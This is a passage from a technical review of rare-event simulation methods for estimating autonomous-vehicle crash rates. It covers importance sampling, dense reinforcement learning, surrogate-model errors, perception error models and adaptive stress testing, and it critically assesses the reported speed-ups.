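Suppose a car in the next lane has a 0.2% chance of cutting in during the next second, and a cut-in would cause a crash 1% of the time. If its other manoeuvres are harmless, the cut-in accounts for all of the car's criticality. With ε at 0.5, the car cuts in about half the time. Each cut-in multiplies the test's weight by 0.002/0.501, or about 0.004, while staying in the lane doubles it.

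Feng and colleagues couldn't calculate the true chance of a crash because the driving software is a black box, so they estimated it with a surrogate model that used two standard formulas for how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. For one car following another, they computed the crash chances by reinforcement learning, which finds by trial and error the actions that lead to a reward, in this case a crash. The computation took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For lane changes, they predicted each vehicle's possible next moves and averaged the crash chances of the car-following situations that would result.

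In the experiments, nearby vehicles made about 381 manoeuvres per mile around one test car and about 351 around another. The program altered 6.5 (1.7%) and 5.4 (1.5%) of these. A 400-metre test therefore has one or two altered manoeuvres on average, so its weight is a product of one or two ratios instead of nearly a hundred.

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for altering so little. The variance of importance sampling is at least γ²(e^D − 1), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the zero-variance distribution and the proposal. Altering every vehicle makes D grow in proportion to the number of vehicles and time steps, so the variance grows exponentially. If the tester alters only the critical manoeuvres, D depends only on them, but the variance gains a second term, which is small if those manoeuvres largely determine whether there is a crash. The proof assumes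 that the critical manoeuvres are independent of the rest of the traffic, which is only roughly true, since a vehicle that cuts in makes others brake.

### Results for two simulated cars

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars. The first used the same kind of standard driving formulas as the surrogate, and the second used a neural network they had trained by reinforcement learning. They ran 400-metre tests until the relative half-width of the 90% confidence interval fell to 0.3.

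| | Formula-driven car | Neural-network car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash in the simulated traffic | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Tests with crude Monte Carlo | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests in the altered traffic, one run | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up in that run | 500 | 6,000 |
| Average over ten runs, ε = 0.1 | 185,000 | 9,400 |
| Average over ten runs, ε = 0.3 | 152,000 | 2,270 |
| Average over ten runs, ε = 0.5 | 114,000 | 6,010 |

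Crude Monte Carlo needs about 30 crashes for this precision. The neural-network car crashed in 4.6% of its 23,200 tests in the altered traffic, or about 1,070 times. This many crashes were needed because their weights were very unequal. The altered traffic therefore reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only 6,000, although it produced crashes nearly 300,000 times as often as natural traffic.

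Testing sped up most with ε at 0.5 for the formula-driven car and 0.3 for the neural-network car. Feng and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a compromise between speed and protection against errors in the surrogate. All three values made testing hundreds of times faster for the first car and more than 10,000 times faster for the second, so the choice of value matters less than using the method.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. For the neural-network car, the ten-run averages are 2.5 to 10 times lower than the single-run result, so the speed-up could be anywhere from 6,000 to 62,000. Part of the variation may come from the stopping rule. A run that stops as soon as its interval looks narrow enough will sometimes stop just before a heavily weighted crash would have widened the interval, as nearly happened in Winkelmann and colleagues' pedestrian tests.

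With ε at 0.5, the extra calculations made a test in the altered traffic only about 10% longer than one in natural traffic. On 500 processor cores, crude Monte Carlo took 19 hours for the formula-driven car, and the altered traffic took about three to five minutes. For the other car, the times were 65 hours and 4 to 17 seconds. A laboratory with a large computer could therefore have tested cars this simple without acceleration, but not with a slow simulator or a real car.

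### Dense reinforcement learning

A fixed ε makes the weights too variable on longer drives. At 6.5 altered manoeuvres per mile, a 25-kilometre drive would have about 100 of them. With ε at 0.5, each would either double the drive's weight or cut it sharply, so the final weight would vary enormously from drive to drive.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability of an adversarial manoeuvre at each moment, from 0.1% to 99.9%. The criticality calculation still picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and the vehicle otherwise behaves naturally. When the probability is very low, natural behaviour leaves the weight almost unchanged. The network can therefore leave most critical moments alone and intervene only in those that help the estimate most.

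The training reward is zero if a test ends without a crash. Otherwise, it is minus the product of two weights, one for the network's current proposal and one for the proposal that generated the training data. The average reward equals minus the second moment of the estimate, so a higher average reward means fewer tests are needed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because most moments of most drives have no bearing on whether the car crashes, and the random variation they add obscures the useful information. Dense reinforcement learning deletes these uncritical moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. In theory, a moment is uncritical if no available manoeuvre would change the expected reward. Feng, Sun and colleagues used the criticality measure to identify such moments.

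They prove that deleting uncritical moments leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Under an assumption that is reasonable early in training, it also multiplies the variance by roughly the fraction of moments that remain. In a separate experiment, they trained a network only to cause as many crashes as possible. Deleting uncritical moments removed 99.3% of the data. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the one trained on all the data made no progress.

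The accuracy of the crash-rate estimate depended heavily on how the training data were generated. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled, the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate. Every crash has a negative reward, so the network can increase its reward by avoiding the kinds of crash that are hardest to estimate. Those crashes then disappear from its training data, so further training does not correct the error. Feng, Sun and colleagues instead generated all the training data from a fixed proposal, in which the chosen vehicle made the adversarial manoeuvre 1% of the time. The estimate then agreed with crude Monte Carlo.

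The table gives the number of tests needed to reach a relative half-width of 0.3 when a formula controls the car, both on simulated highways and at a simulated roundabout modelled on one in Germany.

| Drive | Crude Monte Carlo | Trained environment | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 400 m, three lanes | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 4 km, three lanes | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
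| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |

These speed-ups are no larger than the best ones from 2021, but the method still works on much longer drives. On three lanes, the speed-up fell from 2,100 at 4 kilometres to 940 at 25 kilometres, which Feng, Sun and colleagues give as the average American's one-way commute. These figures exclude the training simulations, which ran on 500 processor cores and took 60,000 time steps per round. A developer could reuse the trained environment for several versions of a car, since it also gave a speed-up of about 1,000 for a second car without retraining.

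In an unusually thorough check against crude Monte Carlo, crash types, impact speeds and near misses all matched within the precision of the tests. However, the crude Monte Carlo run on the two-lane highway produced only about 37 crashes (234 million tests at a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷). These were divided among several crash types, so there were too few to rule out a large error in the rarer types.

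### Track tests with a real car and virtual traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running the Autoware driving software. It drove on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the urban test track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The tracks had no other traffic, but a computer simulated background vehicles and sent their positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The simulator also received the car's position, so the virtual vehicles could react to it.

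The estimated crash rate reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Crude Monte Carlo would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests, which gives speed-ups of about 160,000 and 180,000. These results account for the upper end of the paper's headline speed-up range, 10³ to 10⁵.

The track figures are not comparable with the simulated ones because the traffic was different. The team expected to need around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, too many for a university group, so they replaced it with simpler traffic based on randomised versions of the standard driver formulas. The larger speed-up was therefore achieved on a simpler problem, and a tester using a realistic traffic model can expect a factor nearer 1,000.

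With so few tests, a kind of crash is also more likely to be missed. One that occurs in 1% of tests in the altered traffic has a 21% chance of never appearing in 156 tests. No one checked the result by driving 25 million laps.

The tests used a real car's steering, brakes and planning software, with real delays, but they did not test whether the car could detect other vehicles. The team rendered virtual vehicles into the camera picture, but the driving software got their positions from the radio messages, so a failure to detect a vehicle couldn't cause a crash. A high-precision satellite receiver located the car itself.

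### Errors in the surrogate model

Both environments rely on a surrogate to guess which manoeuvres are dangerous. If the surrogate overestimates the danger of a manoeuvre, the tester wastes simulations on harmless encounters. Underestimating the danger is worse, because the 2021 environment never makes a dangerous manoeuvre more common if the surrogate assigns it zero probability of causing a crash. At a moment that is critical for some other reason, the environment makes the manoeuvre rarer by multiplying its probability by ε.

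The estimate is still unbiased in principle, because every natural manoeuvre keeps a positive probability. But suppose a fifth of the formula-driven car's crashes, or about one per 10 million tests, begin with manoeuvres that the surrogate classifies as harmless. A run of 87,400 tests has less than a 1% chance of including such a crash. Nearly every run would therefore produce an estimate of about 80% of the true crash rate, with a confidence interval that does not reflect the missing crashes.

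Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, deliberately produced such a failure. In their scenario, the car under test passes two vehicles in the next lane, and the rear one may pull out in front of it. When they used a surrogate that drove more conservatively than the car under test to design the altered traffic, the estimate did not reach the crude Monte Carlo value. They attribute this to the environment rarely generating dangerous scenarios that the surrogate would have handled safely.

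To address this, they combine three surrogates, a normal, an aggressive and a cautious driver model, and adjust the mixture during testing. An equal mixture gave the right crash rate for all three cars tested, with 27 to 36 times fewer tests than crude Monte Carlo. They then ran between 35,000 and 49,000 extra tests per car, concentrating on situations where the surrogates' predictions differed most from what the car did, and used the results to calculate the mixture that best matched the car. For a car identical to the normal surrogate, the method correctly gave that surrogate 95% of the weight.

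Tuning the mixture raised the speed-ups to between 43 and 46, reducing the number of tests needed by 22% to 38%. This gain is useful but modest, and most of the improvement in reliability came from using three surrogates rather than from tuning. The method also assumes that at least one surrogate identifies each situation that is dangerous for the car. If all three miss the same situation, adjusting the mixture won't reveal it.

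Another approach corrects the results after the simulations and leaves the choice of scenarios unchanged. It uses a control variate, a quantity whose true average is known and which tends to rise and fall with the results. If the control variate's average in the sample is too high, the crash estimate is probably off as well, and the tester can correct for it. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, built control variates from the proposals of three surrogates. For each simulated scenario, they divided its probability under one surrogate's proposal by its probability under the mixture. The true average of this ratio is exactly 1, so any departure from 1 in the sample average is sampling error. They fitted a linear regression of the weighted crash results on these ratios and used the adjusted average as the crash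 rate.

A long scenario would need a regression coefficient for every combination of surrogates across its time steps, or about 3¹⁰⁰ coefficients for three surrogates and 100 steps. Yang, He and colleagues therefore kept only the moments at which the environment had altered a manoeuvre, which is why the method is called "sparse". In another overtaking scenario, crude Monte Carlo needed 55,000 tests to reach a relative half-width of 0.1 at 90% confidence. Testing in the altered traffic needed 385, and adding control variates reduced that to 12. Over 100 repetitions, the control variates reduced the number of tests by a factor of 28 on average.

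This experiment was close to a best case. The car under test used the same standard driving formula as one of the surrogates, and the theory predicts almost no sampling error when one proposal is nearly ideal. Crashes were also fairly common, at about one in 200 natural tests. Twelve results are very few for fitting a regression and judging its precision. The correction also cannot help with a kind of crash that never occurred, because it only adjusts results the tester already has.

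More recent work updates the surrogate itself. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the initial situation. When tests are plentiful, they pause at regular intervals to retrain the network on the results so far. When tests are scarce, they instead adjust the weights of a mixture of models, because a neural network needs a lot of data. A share ε of the scenarios always comes from natural traffic, and the rest come from situations in which the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

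Yang, Xu and colleagues point out that the natural share guarantees that the tests will eventually cover every failure, although, as with any defensive mixture, a very rare crash that the network misses could take millions of tests to appear. Their main aim is to find failures efficiently, and a surrogate that improves with each round of tests helps them do this.

### "Unbiased" relative to the simulated traffic

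Feng, Sun and colleagues define "unbiased" to mean that the accelerated estimate has the same expected value as an estimate from the unaltered simulated traffic. The mathematics supports this claim about sampling.

Both papers also treat crash rates in the simulated traffic as representative of the real world because the traffic comes from recorded driving. Feng and colleagues compare the formula-driven car's 513,000 miles per crash with 479,000 for human drivers on US highways and conclude that the two are similarly safe. That conclusion depends on the traffic model, which has many simplifications. The table lists the simplifications in the 2021 version of the model and the probable effect of each.

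| Simplification | Probable effect on the simulated crash rate |
|---|---|
| Vehicles choose independently and at the same instant | Too high, because two cars can move into the same gap without noticing each other |
| Every lane change takes one second | Too high, because the vehicle under test has less time to react |
| Drivers make one decision per second | Unclear, because they can neither swerve suddenly nor correct a mistake within the second |
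| Choices depend only on the current situation | Too low, because no driver stays distracted or aggressive for long |
| Braking never exceeds 4 metres per second squared | Too low, because nobody ahead makes an emergency stop |
| Data come from dry highways in daylight, at 20 to 40 metres per second | Too low for driving in general, because there is no rain, darkness or stop-and-go traffic |
| All other road users are vehicles | Too low for driving in general, because there are no pedestrians or cyclists |
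| The tests leave out perception | Too low, because the car never misses what is in front of it |

Some of these errors would partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. One result suggests that the 2021 traffic had too few close cut-ins. In 2,000 kilometres (1,240 miles) of unaltered driving with each test car, no background vehicle cut in within 1.5 seconds of it, or about 45 metres at 30 metres per second. Zhao and colleagues' recordings contain one cut-in by a slower car per 7.64 miles, or about 160 over that distance. Their count includes cut-ins at longer gaps and on other kinds of road, but zero close cut-ins in the simulation still looks low.

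The crash rate also depends on the simulated road. In the 2023 experiments, adding a third lane nearly doubled the formula-driven car's crash rate, so crude Monte Carlo needed 100 million tests instead of 190 million. The 2023 traffic model removed one simplification by letting vehicles make decisions every tenth of a second, but lane changes still took one second and the model still left out the weather.

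Later versions try to make the crashes more realistic. In the October 2026 version, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a simulated driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a period of time, so a lapse of attention can last longer than a single decision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous traffic for unrealistic behaviour, unrealistic motion and the wrong mix of events. It presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current traffic situation and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles.

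## Simulation experiments on missed failure regions and perception errors

An accelerated test that misses a failure region underestimates the crash rate, usually with a narrow confidence interval, as in the earlier example of gentle cut-ins. Some researchers have tried to guarantee that importance sampling covers every failure region. Others have replaced the simulated camera or lidar with a statistical model of its mistakes, which reduces the computation needed for each run but can make the estimated crash rate wrong by many orders of magnitude.

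### A crosswind example

Suppose a car leaves its lane and crashes whenever a crosswind gust from either side exceeds four standard deviations. If gusts follow a standard normal distribution, each side contributes 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, for a total crash rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ per test. If a tester knows only about gusts from the left and centres the proposal distribution on +4, half of the tests end in a crash.

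| | Measured in 10,000 tests | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate per test | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ (± 4%) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second moment divided by the squared crash rate | 5.5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tests needed for 20% precision at 95% confidence | 430 | 10¹⁷ |

The tester has about 5,000 crashes and a narrow confidence interval, but the estimate is half the correct value. A gust of −4 would have a weight of 26 billion, which makes the actual variance so large, but the chance that any of the 10,000 draws falls below −4 is about 6 in a trillion. Crude Monte Carlo, which uses no acceleration, would be far better than this proposal because it would need only 1.5 million tests.

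The missed region may also account for most of the crashes. If the car can withstand only 3.6 standard deviations from the right, the crash rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the tester still reports 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true rate.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the problem gets worse as crashes get rarer. As the threshold rises, the actual ratio of the variance to the squared crash rate grows exponentially, but the measured ratio grows only in proportion to the threshold, so the tester gets almost no warning.

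Drawing half of the gusts from each side fixes the problem in this example, and 430 tests are then enough. But nobody knows how many failure regions a real driving system has, and adaptive searches often miss some. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), the cross-entropy method covered less than half of the true range of failures on three problems with several kinds of failure, including a pendulum and a simulated lunar lander. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a problem with three failure regions in which a light-tailed proposal distribution missed the third and gave a biased estimate. A heavier-tailed proposal was more likely to find it, because more of its draws fall far from the regions already known.

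*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes another option, which is to replace the usual confidence interval with one that holds for any finite number of tests. Such intervals can use Hoeffding's or Bennett's inequality, which depend on the largest possible weight. In the crosswind example, drawing 10% of the tests from ordinary gusts would limit the weights to 10. Hoeffding's inequality would then require about a trillion tests for 20% precision. Bennett's, which also uses a limit on the variance, would require about 30 million, or 20 times as many as crude Monte Carlo. To guarantee that precision with fewer tests, the tester has to assume something about where the crashes are.

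### Dominating points

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, show how to find every failure region when a known formula decides what counts as a failure. They look for dominating points, each of which is the most probable failure in its part of the space. In the crosswind example, these are +4 and −4. With variables scaled to a standard normal distribution, the search works like this:

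1. Find the most probable scenario that ends in failure.
2. Draw a flat boundary through it, at right angles to the line from the average scenario, and set aside everything beyond the boundary.
3. Find the most probable failure among the scenarios that remain, and repeat until there are none.
4. Build the proposal as an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point.

The flat boundaries prevent the enormous weights seen in the crosswind example, because every failure lies beyond the boundary of at least one point in the mixture. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed then grows polynomially as the failure threshold rises, rather than exponentially as it does with crude Monte Carlo.

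The search has to establish that no failures remain, which is impossible for most software but possible for a neural network built from rectified linear units. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive, in which case the unit is on, and zero otherwise. For any given combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation with both continuous and yes-or-no variables, can therefore search all the combinations and prove that it has found every dominating point.

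### Deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation

A complete driving system is too complicated for this search, so Arief, Huang and colleagues train a small neural network to predict which scenarios make the system crash. They deliberately make the predicted region too large, because the network will make mistakes and omitting a failure region would bring back the original problem.

To do this, they assume "orthogonal monotonicity", which means that if a scenario causes a crash, so does any scenario that is at least as extreme in every variable. For example, a car that hits a vehicle braking at 5 metres per second squared would also hit one braking at 6, other things being equal. So if a run is safe, all milder scenarios must be safe too. On a graph, each safe run rules out crashes in a box that stretches from the origin to that scenario.

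In the first of the method's two stages, the tester simulates scenarios from any rare-event sampler, such as the cross-entropy method, and trains the network to separate crashes from safe runs. The tester then sets the network's threshold so that the region it labels safe is as large as possible but still fits inside the boxes. An outer approximation of the failure region is everything outside this safe region, and it contains every crash and some safe scenarios.

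In the second stage, the tester finds the dominating points of this approximation and estimates its probability by importance sampling. The network labels each draw, so this stage needs no further driving simulations. The result is an upper bound on the crash rate.

The boxes alone would also give an upper bound, but their staircase-shaped edge has too many corners. In a two-variable example, the staircase edge had 64 dominating points, while the network's smoother edge had the correct two.

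The method comes with what Arief, Huang and colleagues call a relaxed efficiency certificate. If γ is the crash rate and γ̂ the estimate, the tester chooses a tolerance ε and a probability δ, and the certificate guarantees that

P(γ̂ < (1 − ε)γ) ≤ δ,

with a number of samples that grows only polynomially in ln(1/γ). For crude Monte Carlo, the number grows in proportion to 1/γ. The certificate is "relaxed" because it limits only underestimates. An estimate a hundred times too high would still satisfy it.

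The certificate depends heavily on monotonicity. That assumption fails if a car crashes in violent and very gentle cut-ins but not in moderate ones. After a safe run with a moderate cut-in, the method would classify the gentle ones as safe, and its "upper bound" could then be too low. The assumption also fails for time of day if the danger peaks when the sun is low, as in Winkelmann and colleagues' pedestrian tests. Arief, Huang and colleagues suggest transforming the variables until the failure region is monotone, but doing that reliably would require knowing a lot about how the car fails.

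The scenario variables must also have light tails. The original version assumes normal distributions, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to most light-tailed distributions. The extension still excludes the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution that Zhao and colleagues fitted to cut-in gaps.

In a two-variable example that met its assumptions, the new method gave valid upper and lower bounds on failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. It did so even though its training scenarios came from a cross-entropy search that had missed a failure region. That search used a single normal distribution and found only one of the two dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although their measured relative error was below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy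 with a mixture of two normal distributions also did well, but choosing two requires knowing how many failure regions to look for.

In a harder test, any point outside a five-dimensional ball counted as failure, which gives infinitely many dominating points. Cross-entropy with mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions underestimated the probability each time, again with small measured errors. The new method's bounds remained valid.

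In the driving test, a car controlled by a formula followed a human-driven car for one minute. The lead car changed its throttle at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random variables. Crude Monte Carlo found no crashes in 10,000 runs, so there was no reference value for checking the other methods' estimates. Splitting and cross-entropy with a single normal distribution both gave stable estimates, but these were probably too low, because other methods gave higher ones even though they could also miss crashes.

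Arief and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 samples, or 400 seconds of computing, would show whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of about 1%, while crude Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. The 1% is the error in estimating an upper bound on the crash rate, and the gap between that bound and the crash rate could be larger. They checked monotonicity by plotting pairs of variables from the first five of the 15, with the rest held fixed. The plots are encouraging but far from a proof.

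### Deep Importance Sampling

An upper bound several times too high can still show that a car is safe, but it is little help in choosing between two similar cars. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore drops the outer approximation. Its method, Deep Importance Sampling, trains a network in the same way but chooses the proposal using the network's best estimate of the failure region, then runs the actual system on every draw. This removes the deliberate overestimate, but also the guarantee against an underestimate.

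They compared this with the upper-bound method and with a version of that method that gathers training scenarios in rounds, near the dominating points found so far. One test measured how often a car with a simple controller crashes when one vehicle cuts in front while another follows close behind. The other measured how often a traffic-sign classifier misclassifies a sign after the tester adds random noise to every pixel.

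| Method | Driving: samples for 20% error | Driving: estimate divided by target | Signs: samples for 10% error | Signs: estimate divided by target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 431,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 179,000 | 1.01 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,000 | 5.33 | 118,000 | 14.26 |
| Upper bound, trained in rounds | 40,000 | 2.49 | 199,000 | 9.54 |

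The headline result, 43 times fewer samples at 10% relative error, comes from the traffic sign experiment. In the driving test, the gain was only a factor of 2.4. The close match between the estimate and the target in that test is also weak evidence, because the target came from a million crude runs at a crash rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. It is therefore based on roughly 20 crashes and has a relative standard error of more than 20%.

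With less noise on the signs, misreadings became rarer and the gain rose to 659. Arief, Cen and colleagues calculated the crude Monte Carlo sample size for that comparison rather than running the method. They used an inequality that, at 95% confidence, requires about five times as many samples as the usual normal approximation, so the gain may be overstated.

The sign classifier had far more dominating points than the search could find. Arief, Cen and colleagues stopped the search after 72 hours and used the first 100 points, so the proposal might not cover every failure region. The method may not have saved time either, since a classifier running at only 100 images a second would process 18 million images in about 50 hours. A 72-hour search would make more sense for a simulator that takes seconds or minutes per run.

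The result also shows that the estimated misreading rate depends heavily on the base distribution. With the original noise level, the estimate was about 2 in a million, but the classifier misreads about 1.3% of the ordinary sign photographs in the standard benchmark, which have no added noise. The experiment started from images that the classifier already read correctly, and random pixel noise doesn't represent dirt, shadows and odd viewing angles well.

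### Perception error models

Simulated images take a lot of computing to produce, and a detector may not make the same mistakes on them as on real ones. A perception error model avoids both problems by leaving out the images. The tester runs the real detector on recorded, labelled sensor data, notes which objects it misses or misplaces, and fits a statistical model of how these errors depend on a few properties of each object, such as distance, type and how much of it is hidden. In the simulation, the model draws a random error for each object and passes the result to the driving software.

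According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, rendering and processing images would make simulation require about ten times as much computation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that photorealism may be unnecessary if the simulator reproduces the probabilities of the important errors. This is reasonable, since the planning software receives only the detector's output. But those probabilities are difficult to get right. *EMPERROR* (2024) presents a newer model for finding plausible worst-case errors, and says that earlier models do not fully capture a detector's errors, do not allow random sampling, or both.

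### Automated braking

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* reports an experiment in the CARLA simulator. Two cars travel at 70 kilometres per hour, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes abruptly. The rear car brakes hard if its camera system detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A run lasts five seconds, with 20 detections a second, and counts as a crash if the measured distance falls below 2 metres. The only random element is whether the system detects the car ahead.

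The perception error model is a small neural network trained on 37,498 labelled obstacles from KITTI, a collection of real traffic images. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model rates the missed one as harder to detect about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The importance sampler uses a second network, which sets the detection probability according to the distance between the cars. After ten training rounds of 100 runs, this network kept the probability at 98% to 99.9% while the cars were far apart and lowered it as they got close enough for a missed detection to matter.

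| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection fixed at 50% | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection fixed at 50% | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Detection depends on distance | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed proposal produced more crashes, but they were extremely unlikely and included many missed detections that did not contribute to the crash. The distance-dependent proposal produced crashes that were on average about 10⁶⁹ times as likely under the perception error model. Its estimate is clearly better, though the standard error is about three-quarters of the estimate, and nobody could run enough crude simulations to check it.

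Taken literally, the estimate means one crash in 200 trillion encounters. If every mile driven in the United States included one such encounter, a crash would happen about every 60 years. No camera system is likely to be that reliable, and the error model probably accounts for much of the difference between the estimated and actual crash rates.

### Traffic-rule violations

After their braking experiment, Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a more complete system on a motorway lane change. The car starts at 20 metres per second with a target speed of 30, but a stationary obstacle blocks its lane 25 metres ahead. Another vehicle moves into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and a third merges from the right after one second.

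Innes and Ramamoorthy trained their error model on 65,500 entries from the nuScenes driving dataset to imitate a lidar detector. One part of the model predicts whether the detector misses an obstacle, and another predicts how far it misplaces the obstacles it finds. Tracking software then combines the detections over time, so a single miss does not necessarily cause a problem. Innes and Ramamoorthy checked four rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

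This experiment had a crude Monte Carlo reference, which the braking experiment lacked. For three of the rules, the reference probabilities are between 0.2% and 0.9%. Multilevel splitting came fairly close to these values, while a fixed proposal that missed half of the obstacles gave estimates of about 10⁻⁸.

The cross-entropy importance sampler performed badly in this comparison, and its estimate for the rule against holding up traffic was almost 15 orders of magnitude too low. The braking experiment used the same method. It may have worked better there because the task was simpler, with a single obstacle and a proposal that depended only on distance, but an error this large still casts doubt on the braking estimate. Delecki and colleagues have since used another sampler, which adapts to the current situation, and reported more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four systems.

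### Errors outside the confidence interval

Even a perfect sampler would estimate only the crash rate implied by the perception error model. The braking model, for example, has no false detections, so the simulated car never brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. It also omits weather, time of day and reflections from the road. The paper acknowledges these gaps. It also assumes that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the detector misses 1% of the obstacles to which the model assigns a 1% chance of a miss.

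How a model treats repeated errors may matter even more. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles and a crash requires 20 misses in a row, or one second of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of such a run is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If each miss is instead followed by another 90% of the time, perhaps because glare lasts for several images, the detector can still be 99% accurate overall, but the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻³. The braking model draws each image's result independently given the obstacle's type, position and visibility, so it leaves out lasting causes such as glare.

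Limited training data adds another error. If the detector misses 10 of 1,000 nearby cars in the recordings, the estimated miss rate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the true rate is one standard error higher, 20 independent misses in a row are more than 200 times as likely as the estimate implies. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), changing the assumed chance of overlooking a hazard from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ significantly changed the modelled probability of an accident.

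The estimator's confidence interval includes none of this, because it is calculated as if the perception error model were exact. If each run takes a tenth of the computation, the tester can do ten times as many, which reduces the sampling error by a factor of about three but doesn't reduce the modelling error. Innes and Ramamoorthy's 100,000 reference runs can't be used to detect the modelling error either, because they use the same perception error model as the accelerated runs.

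The fivefold overestimate from Winkelmann and colleagues' simulator with a statistical camera model gives some idea of the size of the error, although that simulator may also have differed from the detailed one in other ways. A tester could do as they did and use the faster simulator only to choose the proposal. Mistakes in the perception error model would then mainly increase the number of runs needed, provided the proposal still covered every kind of crash.

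## Searches for adversarial scenarios

Importance sampling requires the tester to know how probable each scenario is. Many researchers drop that requirement and search for any scenario in which the vehicle under test crashes. These adversarial searches are good at exposing faults in driving software, and some of them cause a crash in more than 90% of their scenarios. That percentage doesn't measure how often the vehicle would crash on the road, because the scenarios weren't chosen according to how likely they are. Some of the crashes are also unrealistic or impossible for any driver to avoid.

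### What a search can look for

A search can look for any failure, look for the most likely failure, or sample failures in proportion to their probability. In the earlier exponential example, a cut-in's inverse time to collision has mean 1, and the car crashes when this value exceeds 12. A search for any failure might return a cut-in at 60, which does cause a crash but is almost 10²¹ times less probable than one at 12. A search for the most likely failure returns a value just above 12. Sampling in proportion to probability gives values above 12 that average 13, the same mix of crashes that ordinary traffic would eventually produce.

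Only proportional sampling leads to a crash rate, and the sample alone shows only the mix of crashes. To estimate the rate, the tester has to fit a proposal distribution to the sample and run importance sampling, or use a method such as multilevel splitting that gives both the mix and the rate.

Two cars can have very different crash rates even if their most likely failures are equally probable, so the probability of the most likely failure is a poor substitute for the crash rate. Suppose a scenario has five independent standard normal variables. One car crashes when a particular variable exceeds 4. Another crashes whenever the scenario is more than 4 standard deviations from the average in any direction. The most likely crash is equally probable for both cars, but the first car crashes in 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ of tests and the second in 0.7%, about 200 times as often.

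### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by treating the search as a sequence of decisions. At each time step, a program called the solver chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. Engineers first applied the method to aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

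If aₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the situation at that moment, the goal is to maximise

Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

over all runs that end in a failure, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) sets out. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best run is the most probable one.

The solver also needs guidance before it has found its first crash. Koren and colleagues therefore use this reward:

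- 0 when the car hits a pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) at every step before that, where M is the Mahalanobis distance, or how many standard deviations the disturbance is from its average
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian, if time runs out without a crash

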